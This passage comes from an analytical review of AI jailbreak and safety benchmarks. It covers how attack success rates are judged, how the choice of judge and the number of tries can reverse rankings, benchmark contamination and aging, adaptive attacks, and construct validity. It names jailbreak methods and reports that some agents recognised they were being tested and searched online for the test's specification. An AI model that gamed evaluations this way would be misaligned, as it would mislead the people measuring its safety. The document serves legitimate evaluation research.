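| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The low-resource-language attack ranked first of the eight attacks under two of the judges and last under the third. It comes from the 2023 paper whose 43% result Souly and colleagues could not reproduce. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the attack's final answers from Vicuna, all of which the refusal search had counted as successes, and found that 31 only repeated the request in English.

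No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, while the Qwen3 judge counted 56 out of 150. The two may use different definitions of harm, or one may be misjudging this attack's style of answer. Without human labels for each answer, the study can't show which.

Changing the number of tries also reversed a ranking. In the main test on Vicuna, an attack called rewriting could generate up to 25 answers per request and scored 64%, while DeepInception generated one and scored 32%. When each could generate at most five, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. The second test also cut rewriting's separate searches from five to one, so the limit on answers may explain only part of the change.

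Nguyen and colleagues then asked Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, with no attack. Under the refusal search, the success rate was 100%, because every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase. It was 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated the rate at about 42%, without written criteria.

Even the lower figures are a concern, because Llama 2 had scored zero under all three judges when each request was made only once. If every try had the same chance of success, a chance of about 0.7% would be enough to produce a 50% success rate over 100 tries. A single round of 50 requests would then produce no successes about 70% of the time. A model can therefore score zero on a benchmark and still fail fairly often when users keep asking.

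The study is small, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. They did not repeat the full experiment or check the Qwen3 judge against independent labels, and two of the attacks used the same model while searching for successful prompts. The reversals are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them all, but the exact rates could change substantially in another run.

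### Reviewers or convenience

Conference review may encourage researchers to rely on attack success rate (ASR), since they can easily satisfy a reviewer who asks for another baseline by reporting another percentage. But researchers would have reason to use the metric even without reviewers, because a computer can calculate it with little effort.

Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on human ratings for 1,361 answers, or about $1.84 per answer. With their automatic judge, they could run a dozen attacks on all 313 requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Human ratings of those 3,756 answers would have cost about $6,900 at $1.84 each. They note that manual grading also prevents researchers from improving an attack quickly, because people have to read the results of each new version. Researchers would face this problem even if they never submitted to a conference.

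Convenience explains automatic scoring well, but it doesn't fully explain why researchers reduce the results to one pass-or-fail percentage. StrongREJECT's graded score is no harder to produce, and a team that has already run several configurations could publish all the results with little extra work. Reviewers' demand for comparisons might encourage the use of a single number, but so might leaderboards, short abstracts and developers who want to track one figure from month to month.

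There is also some evidence against a strong effect of review. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their released code. Reviewers who insisted on comparable numbers would presumably have objected more often, so it seems more likely that many accept numbers that look comparable. NeurIPS has also published work that criticises the usual practice, including StrongREJECT in its Datasets and Benchmarks track and *Comparison requires valid measurement* in its position paper track.

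Ease of automation is therefore probably enough to explain most of the reliance on ASR, with review adding some pressure to report a single headline figure. ICLR's public reviews would allow a better test. A researcher could find papers submitted with graded scores or expert readings and count how often reviewers asked for a success rate instead.

### The case for a flawed common number

Despite the problems with ASR, researchers have reason to use a common measure. They had none before 2024, which led to nine incompatible set-ups and many published attacks that supposedly worked nearly every time.

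Even with an imperfect standard, Mazeika and colleagues learned things that separate studies could not show. They found no attack that worked well on every model and no model that resisted every attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, contrary to earlier findings. The researchers also used the benchmark to develop a training method. One strong attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against a model trained this way, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2-7B. The benchmark showed that the method helped less against attacks unlike the one used in training.

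The error formula gives a further reason. If a judge has the same t and f for every attack, and t is larger than f, a higher true rate always produces a higher expected rate, so the expected rates rank the attacks correctly even though the percentages are wrong.

A judge whose error rates vary between attacks can still rank two attacks correctly if their true success rates are far enough apart. Suppose that, depending on the attack, the judge recognises between 80% and 95% of successes and counts between 5% and 30% of failures as successes. An attack with a true rate of 10% would then score at most 36.5%, and one with a true rate of 50% would score at least 42.5%, so apart from random variation the judge could not reverse their order. It could, however, reverse the order of attacks with true rates of 10% and 40%. With errors of this size, a gap of five or ten points in a results table is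 very weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

A common number can also do harm, because researchers can game it. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had reported results on the same metric that the papers' attacks optimised. HarmBench's reserved test set and JailbreakBench's ban on using its judge during development make such gaming harder.

Teams could keep reporting attack success rates and also publish what readers need to interpret them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating the success criterion and the number of tries, and testing unmodified requests with the same number of tries as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues add that teams should report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack where the errors might differ.

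The last of these takes the most work. If the bank-fraud team had its three investigators check 100 answers for each of five attacks, it would need 125 expert hours, which is too many for the first five days of the NeurIPS discussion but feasible over the whole period. The estimates would still be rough. If the judge miscounted eight of 80 failures as successes for one attack, the 95% confidence interval for f would run from about 5% to 19%. That is precise enough to distinguish a judge that inflates a true 20% success rate to 26% from one that inflates it to 42%.

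## How long a safety benchmark stays useful

An attack success rate can be accurate on the day a team publishes it and nearly useless two years later, when people use different models and attackers use different methods. Safety benchmarks age for four main reasons:

| Cause | Effect on the results | Possible repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models improve | Nearly all models get similar scores | Harder requests |
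| New attacks replace old ones | Scores understate what current attacks can do | Newer attacks |
| Test items enter training data | Models do better on these items than on similar ones | New or secret items |
| Code stops running | Researchers can't get a score, or they repair the code in different ways | Fixed software versions and regular maintenance |

As models improve, a benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that scores bunch near the limit and no longer separate the models. Suppose one model answers 1 of 100 harmful requests and another answers 3. The 95% confidence intervals for their true rates run from about 0.2% to 5.4% and from 1.0% to 8.5%, so the benchmark can't show which model is safer. If the developers' older models had answered 30 and 60 of the requests, the difference would have been obvious.

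Old attacks often work less well on newer models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce some of the success rates reported in the papers that introduced the attacks. They suggest this is partly because earlier models were easier to attack. But some attacks become more effective as models improve. If an attack puts a request into code, a weak model may give a harmless answer because it doesn't understand the request, while a stronger model understands it and may comply.

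A developer can train on a benchmark's requests deliberately, or by accident when collecting web pages that contain them. The model may then learn to refuse those requests without becoming any safer on similar ones. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, an essay on testing AI agents that do security work, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that familiarity with a benchmark's format could raise scores even if a model never saw the items. They also cite a case in which agents with web access recognised that they were being tested and searched online for the test's specification, so keeping the items out of training data isn't always enough.

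If the success rate of attacks on a model falls from 40% to 5%, the model may have become safer, the attacks may have become outdated, or the requests may have leaked into its training data. Testing the model with new requests of the same kind and with new attacks can help distinguish these causes. If the model refuses the old requests far more often than the new ones, it has probably seen the old ones. If a new attack works much better than the old attacks on the same requests, the old attacks are probably outdated.

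### JailbreakBench from preprint to conference

A benchmark can start to age before its conference takes place. The dates for JailbreakBench show how much changed in about eight months:

| 2024 | JailbreakBench | New models and attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | First preprint (28 March), with four target models and three attacks | |
| April | | Random-search attack (2 April); Llama 3 |
| May | | GPT-4o |
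| June | Submission to NeurIPS, around the start of the month | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| July | NeurIPS releases main-track reviews (30 July) | Llama 3.1 |
| September | NeurIPS accepts the paper | o1-preview; Red Queen attack |
| October | Fifth version of the preprint (31 October) | ActorAttack |
| December | Conference | o1 |

Red Queen and ActorAttack spread a harmful request over several messages, whereas the attacks in JailbreakBench use a single prompt. Adding the multi-message attacks to JailbreakBench would have required a different kind of test.

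The team updated its attacks and judge but kept its four original targets, adding none of the new models in the table. By the time of the conference, the two open targets were more than a year old.

The conference calendar explains only part of this delay. The team could have added a model between submission and the final version, but it had a good reason not to, since other groups were already comparing their results on the original four. A public leaderboard can also accept new results at any time. The paper's success rates, however, date from 2024 and don't reflect current models or attacks.

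### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Defences that passed fixed tests have repeatedly failed against attacks designed specifically to beat them. Researchers call these attacks adaptive. The tester studies how the defence works, tries an attack, sees why it failed and revises it.

A fixed attack set does not measure how well a model resists attackers who adapt. Suppose the bank-fraud benchmark has five attacks, and a developer trains a model to refuse prompts in those five styles. The attacks' success rate falls from 40% to 2%. This is an improvement if criminals keep using the same five attacks, but criminals who find that these no longer work will try others. The 2% therefore measures resistance only to attacks that existed when the team built the benchmark.

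A safety benchmark can become less useful even if developers have never seen it. Attack papers are public, and any competent developer will train against the best-known attacks. The benchmark's attacks come from the same papers, so its scores increasingly measure how well developers have kept up with the literature.

On JailbreakBench, Llama-2 looked almost immune to jailbreaks until April, when a paper on adaptive attacks introduced an attack that worked on the same model.

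Some newer benchmarks adapt their attacks to how the model responds. *MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a simulated phone, with 520 tasks across 28 apps. When an agent refuses or fails a harmful task, it uses the failure to choose a different approach, but keeps the same harmful outcome and the same check for it. This method reached a 100% success rate against one model, Qwen3.5-122B.

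That figure isn't comparable with a success rate from one attempt per task, because the system kept retrying the tasks it had failed. Results from adaptive tests are generally hard to compare, because each model faces different attacks and a model can look safer if the tester was less skilled or gave up sooner. Reports of adaptive tests therefore need to include the budget, such as the number of attempts or hours of work.

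Fixed attacks are still useful for comparing models under identical conditions and for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. A high success rate on a fixed set is good evidence of a problem if the judge is reliable, but a low rate is much weaker evidence of safety.

### Whether the code still runs

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, did the most detailed study of safety benchmarks' code. They searched for every benchmark paper on jailbreaks, hallucination or prompt injection (text planted in a model's input to divert the model from its task) that appeared between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 1 November 2024. They found 31 and compared them with 382 papers on the same topics that did not introduce a benchmark.

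Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the example scripts in each benchmark's public code and data repository. They allowed up to four hours for setup and debugging and kept the better of their two results.

| Result | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Ran without changes | 12 (39%) |
| Ran after changes | 9 (29%) |
| Did not run | 3 (10%) |
| Had no public code | 7 (23%) |

Twelve of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran without changes, which is half of the 24 that had code. Chu and colleagues write that 61% of repositories require modifications, but this figure includes the benchmarks that had no code and those that never ran.

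Getting an example to work took about two hours on average. The most common obstacles were mismatched software versions and file paths that didn't exist on the new machine. Only 16% of the benchmarks had flawless installation instructions. The researchers had experience with language models, so other users would probably need longer.

Many of these problems arise because benchmarks rely on other people's software. Of the 27 repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library, which changed the way programs call its models in version 1.0. That change caused problems in six of them. Four used the old commands without specifying which version of the library they needed, and two mixed old and new commands, so no single version of the library would run all their code.

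Both researchers got the benchmarks running, but they fixed these failures differently. One rewrote the commands, while the other wrote extra code to make the old commands work or altered the library itself. Two research groups that did the same would report scores under the same benchmark name from different code. Chu and colleagues didn't measure whether the fixes changed any scores, so the effect could be negligible or large.

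The study found no significant improvement in runnability over time. However, its sample includes only two benchmarks from the first half of 2023 and three from the second half of 2024, so the test could have missed a substantial change. Benchmark papers did better than the comparison papers in some respects. Of the benchmark papers, 87% had an accessible repository, compared with 44% of the others, and the benchmark papers' code scored slightly higher on an automated check of coding standards.

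### Which benchmarks researchers cite

Researchers may keep using a benchmark even when its code is poor. Chu and colleagues measured adoption by citation density, the average number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations.

Citation density was most strongly associated with the prominence of a paper's authors. Its rank correlation with the highest h-index among them was 0.71, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. (An author with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each.) Well-known researchers may attract attention regardless of what they publish, or they may build better benchmarks, and the study can't separate these explanations.

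Benchmarks with runnable code had a higher citation density than those without accessible code (p = 0.004), but the difference was significant only for code that ran unmodified. The comparison group had no accessible code, so this doesn't show that researchers avoid a benchmark because its code is broken. Coding standards and maintenance did not correlate significantly with citations.

Chu and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by whether they were published at leading conferences, published at other conferences, or available only as preprints or workshop papers. Citation density did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.072). If acceptance at a leading conference largely determined which benchmarks researchers adopt, the groups should differ clearly.

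But 31 papers are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the p-value is not far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study also recorded each paper's status on 1 November 2024, when some recent preprints were probably still under review. AgentHarm, for example, was under review at ICLR on that date and would have counted as unpublished if the sample included it. In a separate survey of 42 researchers with experience in the field, 17 thought that where a paper is published affects its influence and 21 thought it doesn't.

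Citations are also an imperfect measure of use. A paper may cite a benchmark only to explain why it used another one, and a company may run a benchmark for years without citing it.

### What NeurIPS requires authors to release

Conference rules can make authors release working code at least once. For the 2026 Evaluations and Datasets track, NeurIPS requires a benchmark suite's code to be executable at submission, and all code and data to be public by the camera-ready deadline.

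Authors can keep a dataset private during review, for example by sharing a link only with reviewers. If they don't make it public after acceptance, NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference and its proceedings. Authors must also document the risk of misuse and any steps to reduce it.

In its guide for authors, NeurIPS (2026) allows a team to require users to apply for access if this is necessary for the public good, as with sensitive medical data. The application process must be open to a large section of the public, give quick access and remain in place for many years. NeurIPS calls this an "exceptional measure" and may reject papers that misuse it. A similar exception already existed in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ*.

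A team may also keep some test items secret to prevent contamination, but the public part of the dataset has to be the paper's main contribution. The bank-fraud team could therefore publish 100 of its 150 requests, but probably not just ten. A team that wants to keep its whole attack set secret might do better to submit a paper on its method, since NeurIPS doesn't require code for every kind of contribution.

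The rules also limit corrections during review. NeurIPS reserves the right to remove a paper if its dataset changes after submission in a way that invalidates the reviews. This stops authors from having one dataset reviewed and publishing another. But if a reviewer finds that 15 of the bank-fraud team's 100 requests are ambiguous, the team has to judge how many it can safely replace. Correcting a few typos is very unlikely to get the paper removed, but rewriting a large part of the benchmark might.

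The release rule doesn't ensure that code keeps working. A benchmark that runs in May 2026 can fail in 2027 because a library has changed, and by then its authors may have moved on to other work. *Expanding HarmBench* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the HarmBench team planned no follow-up but approved of outsiders extending the work. Authors can delay the problem by specifying exact software versions or by packaging the software environment with the benchmark. Only one of the benchmarks that Chu and colleagues tested came with its environment packaged.

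### Reproducibility against contamination and misuse

Releasing a benchmark openly lets other people find its mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that some "prohibited" requests in an earlier study didn't break OpenAI's policy, and they could do this only because they could read the requests. If the judge is public, researchers can also check its errors on their own data and rescore old answers.

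Publishing a benchmark's requests and judge makes it easier to defeat. A developer can train on the requests. A public judge helps even more, because the developer can run it on every answer before the user sees it and block whatever it flags. The model would then get a perfect safety score, even if the judge misses many harmful answers.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, estimated the severity of each, and tried to score how well 26 benchmarks guard against them. Every risk starts with a likelihood of 1, and a benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce it. For example, they gave a severity of 0.8 to the risk that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 0.7, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the benchmark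 earns the difference, 0.56 points.

AILuminate, a general safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, scored 75 out of 100 for longevity. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52, and none of the other 24 benchmarks scored above 28. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to academic researchers' goals. They say researchers are strongly encouraged to publish data, and cite the NeurIPS benchmark track as an example.

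This is some of the most direct evidence that conference norms affect how long a benchmark lasts, but it is weaker than it looks. The longevity scores measure precautions, not how long the benchmarks actually stayed useful, and many of those precautions involve secrecy, so open benchmarks were almost bound to score badly. The team compared the scores with how fast models improved on seven benchmarks. Models improved most slowly on the private ARC-AGI set, but the team considered the sample far too small to draw conclusions. Some team members had also worked on AILuminate.

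Misuse is a separate concern from contamination. Chu and colleagues found ethical guidance in only two of the 31 benchmarks' repositories (6%), although most of the papers discuss ethics. Thirteen of the 31 were hallucination benchmarks, which may have little dangerous content to warn about, but jailbreak benchmarks often contain such material. JailbreakBench's public collection contained 1,803 responses from four models, 940 of them marked as successful jailbreaks. The responses included phishing instructions and defamatory articles, and the collection had no warning or access control.

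A warning alone would probably do little, since a criminal can ignore it. Restricting access to the responses would be more effective, and the team could still publish the requests and scoring code. Researchers who wanted to test a new judge on the old responses would have to apply for them. Chu and colleagues didn't look for cases of misuse, so it is unclear how much the responses add to what criminals can already find or generate.

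Secrecy has drawbacks too, as the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark shows. Maple, Yucel and colleagues withhold the attacks, the transformed prompts and the details of the judge to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the material, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack code. The team disclosed that one of the systems it tested, a Qwen model, had also been used to generate the prompts for one attack, but estimated that this would not change the model's grade. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the overlap themselves, so they have to trust the team to report such mistakes.

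For an academic benchmark, publishing most of the requests and keeping a smaller set secret seems a reasonable compromise. A model that does much better on the public requests than on the secret ones has probably trained on the public ones. This comparison works only if both sets are equally difficult and the team can test models without revealing the secret requests to the models' developers. The case for secrecy is stronger for a benchmark that companies use to decide whether to release a model, because developers have more reason to game it.

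### Benchmarks designed for renewal

Another approach is to replace the test items regularly. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automate most of this work in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They start with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and run existing attacks on four small open models to produce a large pool of attack prompts. They then test the prompts on the same models and keep the 500 that work best. Every model under test gets these 500 prompts, so the comparison is fair and the compute-heavy attacks run only once. When new attacks or models appear, the team can add them and repeat the process.

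They tested several ways to choose the 500 prompts. The table gives the average success rate across ten models that played no part in the selection, and the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap:

| Prompts | Average success rate | Model pairs separated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench requests without an attack | 18.4% | 75.6% |
| WildJailbreaks, an existing fixed set | 63.2% | 86.7% |
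| Random choice from the new pool | 53.1% | 86.7% |
| Prompts that worked on the most models | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% |

Choosing the most successful prompts raised the average success rate but left out more than a fifth of the original requests. It also made the models harder to tell apart, because most prompts then worked on most models. Choosing the best prompts for each request avoided most of these losses. The gain over HarmBench is less impressive than it looks, because researchers are meant to combine HarmBench's requests with attacks.

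Renewal also makes results harder to compare over time. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without any of its original prompts and compared how the two versions ranked ten models. The Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.822, which means that 41 of the 45 pairs of models stayed in the same order and four switched. A model's rank is therefore fairly stable, but a change of one place may be due only to the new prompts.

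A real update would probably change the ranking more, since this test didn't add new attacks. Success rates are even harder to compare across versions. If the attack success rate against a model is 40% on one version and 55% on the next, the model may have become less safe, or the new prompts may just be more effective. The process also relies on published attacks, so it keeps a benchmark up to date but doesn't test resistance to future attacks.

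### Paired measurements at MLCommons

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark measures each model twice. Maple, Yucel and colleagues put 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first as plain requests and then in the form of known attacks. They call the difference the resilience gap:

resilience gap = unsafe rate under attack − unsafe rate for plain requests

Overall, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The separate categories show why the plain requests are useful:

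| Category | Plain requests | Under attack | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Under attack, the rates of unsafe answers for violent crimes and sexual content are only one percentage point apart. But models nearly always refused plain requests about violent crimes, so the attacks caused most of the unsafe answers there. For sexual content, the models gave slightly more unsafe answers without any attack. The plain-request rates come from only 192 answers per category (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three answers.

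Three of the larger models had negative gaps, meaning they did better under attack. They may have recognised the attacks and refused, or failed to understand the altered prompts. The judge may also have made different mistakes on answers given with and without attacks. When the team checked it against human labels, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses. That is higher than the unsafe rate in any row of the table, so it clearly can't be the error rate for the whole benchmark. It was probably so high because the labelled answers all came from attacks and were harder to judge.

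The previous version, 0.5, had reported a gap of 19.8 points for text models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against interpreting the fall to 7.57 as a large improvement in safety, because they had changed the models, requests, attacks and judge. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result, so the larger models account for much of the fall.

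The plain requests therefore help readers interpret one version, but they don't make different versions comparable, because the gap still depends on which attacks the team chose. The gap can also grow when a model has become no easier to attack. The 264 requests come from a public practice set, and a developer who trains a model to refuse them in their plain form will lower the rate for plain requests. If the rate under attack stays the same, the gap increases.

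MLCommons also gives each model a grade, which for most models depends on how its unsafe rate compares with that of a reference model. A model with a rate of 24% would get "Good" if the reference had 20%, because its rate is 1.2 times as high. If a later version used a reference with a rate of 12%, the same model would get "Fair", because its rate would be twice as high. This is sensible for a buyer choosing among current models, but confusing for someone following one model over several years.

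### Linking old and new versions

Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, which tracks a basket of goods that changes as people buy different things. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison over time and adding a changing set based on recent vulnerabilities and attacks, but they don't test how well this works. They warn that older security datasets became obsolete within two years but stayed in use for more than a decade, so a stable set can remain in use after it stops being useful.

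Statisticians can link two baskets by pricing both over the same period. A benchmark team could similarly link two versions of a benchmark by running several models on both. Suppose model A scores 40% on the old version and 60% on the new one, while model B scores 20% and 35%. A later model that scores 35% on the new version would probably have scored around 20% on the old one. With ten models and 500 prompts, each update would require 5,000 extra answers, which cost little to grade with an automatic judge. But this works only while the old models are still available. MLCommons lost two of its ten chosen models shortly after selecting them because the company that hosted them changed its service.

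Linking also assumes that the new version is harder for all models by roughly the same amount. The April 2024 attack in JailbreakBench would break this assumption, because it did about as well as the best original attack against Vicuna but far better against Llama-2. No conversion from old scores to new ones could have predicted both results, so the team would have had to retest every older model.

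## What published safety benchmarks cover, and how far review explains it

Most published safety benchmarks test risks that researchers already know about and report the result as a pass rate. Reviewers who reward quick, comparable numbers could have produced this pattern, but so could several other causes. Nobody seems to have made the comparisons that would tell these causes apart.

### The review of 210 benchmarks

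Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched arXiv and the proceedings of conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics for papers that mentioned a benchmark and a word such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial". They coded the benchmarks in batches and stopped finding new patterns after 160, but continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result.

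| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use a fixed dataset | 186 | 89% |
| Test known risks with preset triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions | 166 | 79% |
| Test single exchanges rather than longer interactions | 143 | 68% |
| Base their definitions or measures on an outside framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| State which risks they cover or leave out | 72 | 34% |
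| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Give a principled basis for those levels | 14 | 7% |

These percentages describe the 210 benchmarks better than they describe the field. Stopping when no new patterns appear is a good way to find kinds of weakness, but not to estimate how common each is. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends.

Two of the counts are also ambiguous. The 166 appear to include benchmarks that rely only partly on pass/fail results. Yu and colleagues describe the 72 both as benchmarks that state the risks they uncover and as benchmarks that state the risks they don't cover. The second description fits better because they use the figure to support their advice to document blind spots.

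They sorted risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them. The 170 benchmarks test for documented failures, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 test for new forms of a known risk, often by varying attack prompts automatically. Five cover problems that other researchers understand but safety testers tend to overlook, such as how a model performs on data unlike its training data. Only two are open-ended enough to reveal risks nobody had foreseen, such as herding among several AI agents.

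The sorting involves judgement. Yu and colleagues put HarmBench among the 33 and JailbreakBench among the 170, although both run known attacks on a preset list of harmful requests.

The large share of known risks is weak evidence of reviewers' influence, because a fixed set of tasks can hardly test for a danger its designers haven't thought of. The 166 benchmarks that use a pass rate are more informative, because a benchmark can be scored in other ways. It could give more weight to instructions for a bomb than to an insulting joke, for example, but only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity.

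Fourteen of those 36 base their levels on earlier research, industry standards or AI companies' usage policies. The others use their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues count StrongREJECT among the 36, which seems generous because its score reflects usefulness. A detailed answer about a minor offence can score higher than a vague one about a serious crime.

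### Refusal rates and exposure

A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make the request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, taking refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their summary table swaps the refusal rates and the results for violence and sexual content, so neither row follows from the formula. A fuller table in their appendix has the right refusal rates, which give these results:

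| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused queries per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only about four points apart, but the estimated frequency is nearly ten times as high for sexual content. The summary table gives the opposite impression. The estimates assume that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, which may be wrong. They also ignore severity, so they don't show that sexual content is more dangerous.

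Weighting results by how many people use each model can make a benchmark worse at comparing models. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health and estimated the potential harm from poor responses in suicide-attempt scenarios. The estimate was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol as for Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, although 12.5% of each model's responses fell below the threshold for a good one. They assumed that 59% of the teenagers used ChatGPT and 3% used Claude, which more than accounts for the gap. A parent choosing a chatbot would learn more from the unweighted rates, though a regulator might want the weighted estimate.

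### The review of 445 conference benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied construct validity, which is how far a test measures what it is said to measure. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, including NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. A keyword search and screening by GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose and coded the final 445.

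Only about 8% of the benchmarks concern alignment, so the results mostly describe tests of reasoning, coding and other abilities. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers. Their average agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers often found contested definitions in alignment benchmarks, which measure things like "harmlessness". About 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

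Most of the scoring was automatic. At least 81% of the benchmarks checked some answers for an exact match, while 13% used human ratings and fewer than 2% relied on them alone.

All 445 papers had passed peer review, so their common weaknesses show what reviewers will accept, but not what they asked for. A team can calculate a confidence interval for a pass rate in a few minutes, so it could add one even during a five-day rebuttal. If reviewers regularly insisted on one, far more than 16% of the papers would probably have included it.

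This complicates the idea that reviewers push benchmarks towards whatever is quick. Reviewers may push for extra models, as the ICLR studies of common complaints suggest, while neglecting statistics that would take less time. Bean and colleagues did not compare the reviews with the papers, which would be necessary to find out.

### Safety scores that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made a well-known criticism of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, where they argued that many of them mostly measure general capability. If so, a developer could train a larger model, get a better "safety" score and present this as progress on safety.

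They combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which models differ most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with the safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer.

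| Benchmark or attack | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on overseeing AI | 0.89 |
| ANLI | Language problems designed to fool older models | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Human preferences in conversation | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to harmful requests | −0.31 |
| TAP jailbreaks | Resistance to harmful requests | −0.43 |
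| WMDP biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. The criticism therefore applies strongly to some benchmarks but not to jailbreak tests, on which more capable models tended to do slightly worse.

A correlation across models doesn't show why two scores rise together. Newer models are usually more capable and have often had more safety training, so a benchmark could correlate with capability even if it measured the effects of that training. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. It could be perfect even if safety scores rose only from 60% to 62% between the weakest model and the strongest. A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an Alignment Forum summary of the paper, asked how the "slope" the paper mentions relates to its correlations. The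 summary treats correlation as a starting point for deciding which safety properties will improve as models become more capable.

Later tests support part of the criticism. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety, and kept 48 after removing those with saturated scores or formatting problems. They relied on two ideas from psychology, that tests of the same thing should rank models similarly (convergent validity) and that tests of different things should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these as the core of construct validity.

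Safety benchmarks on bias or on refusing harmful requests often gave results that conflicted with others of the same kind, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability tests was strongly negative.

BBQ, a common test of social bias, includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, such as which of two people is strong. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than on other bias tests.

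Two benchmarks can disagree without either being faulty, because "bias" and "refusal" cover many behaviours, as Desai and colleagues themselves note. But such disagreement means that readers can't assume two benchmarks with the same label are interchangeable.

The same is true of tests for AI agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how three benchmarks rank the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89 out of 1. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model.

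Another problem is that R-Judge's main score can reward a model for calling everything unsafe. The score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 52.7%, so the program would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. The link with capability also depends on which score is used. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records recognised had a correlation of only 0.16.

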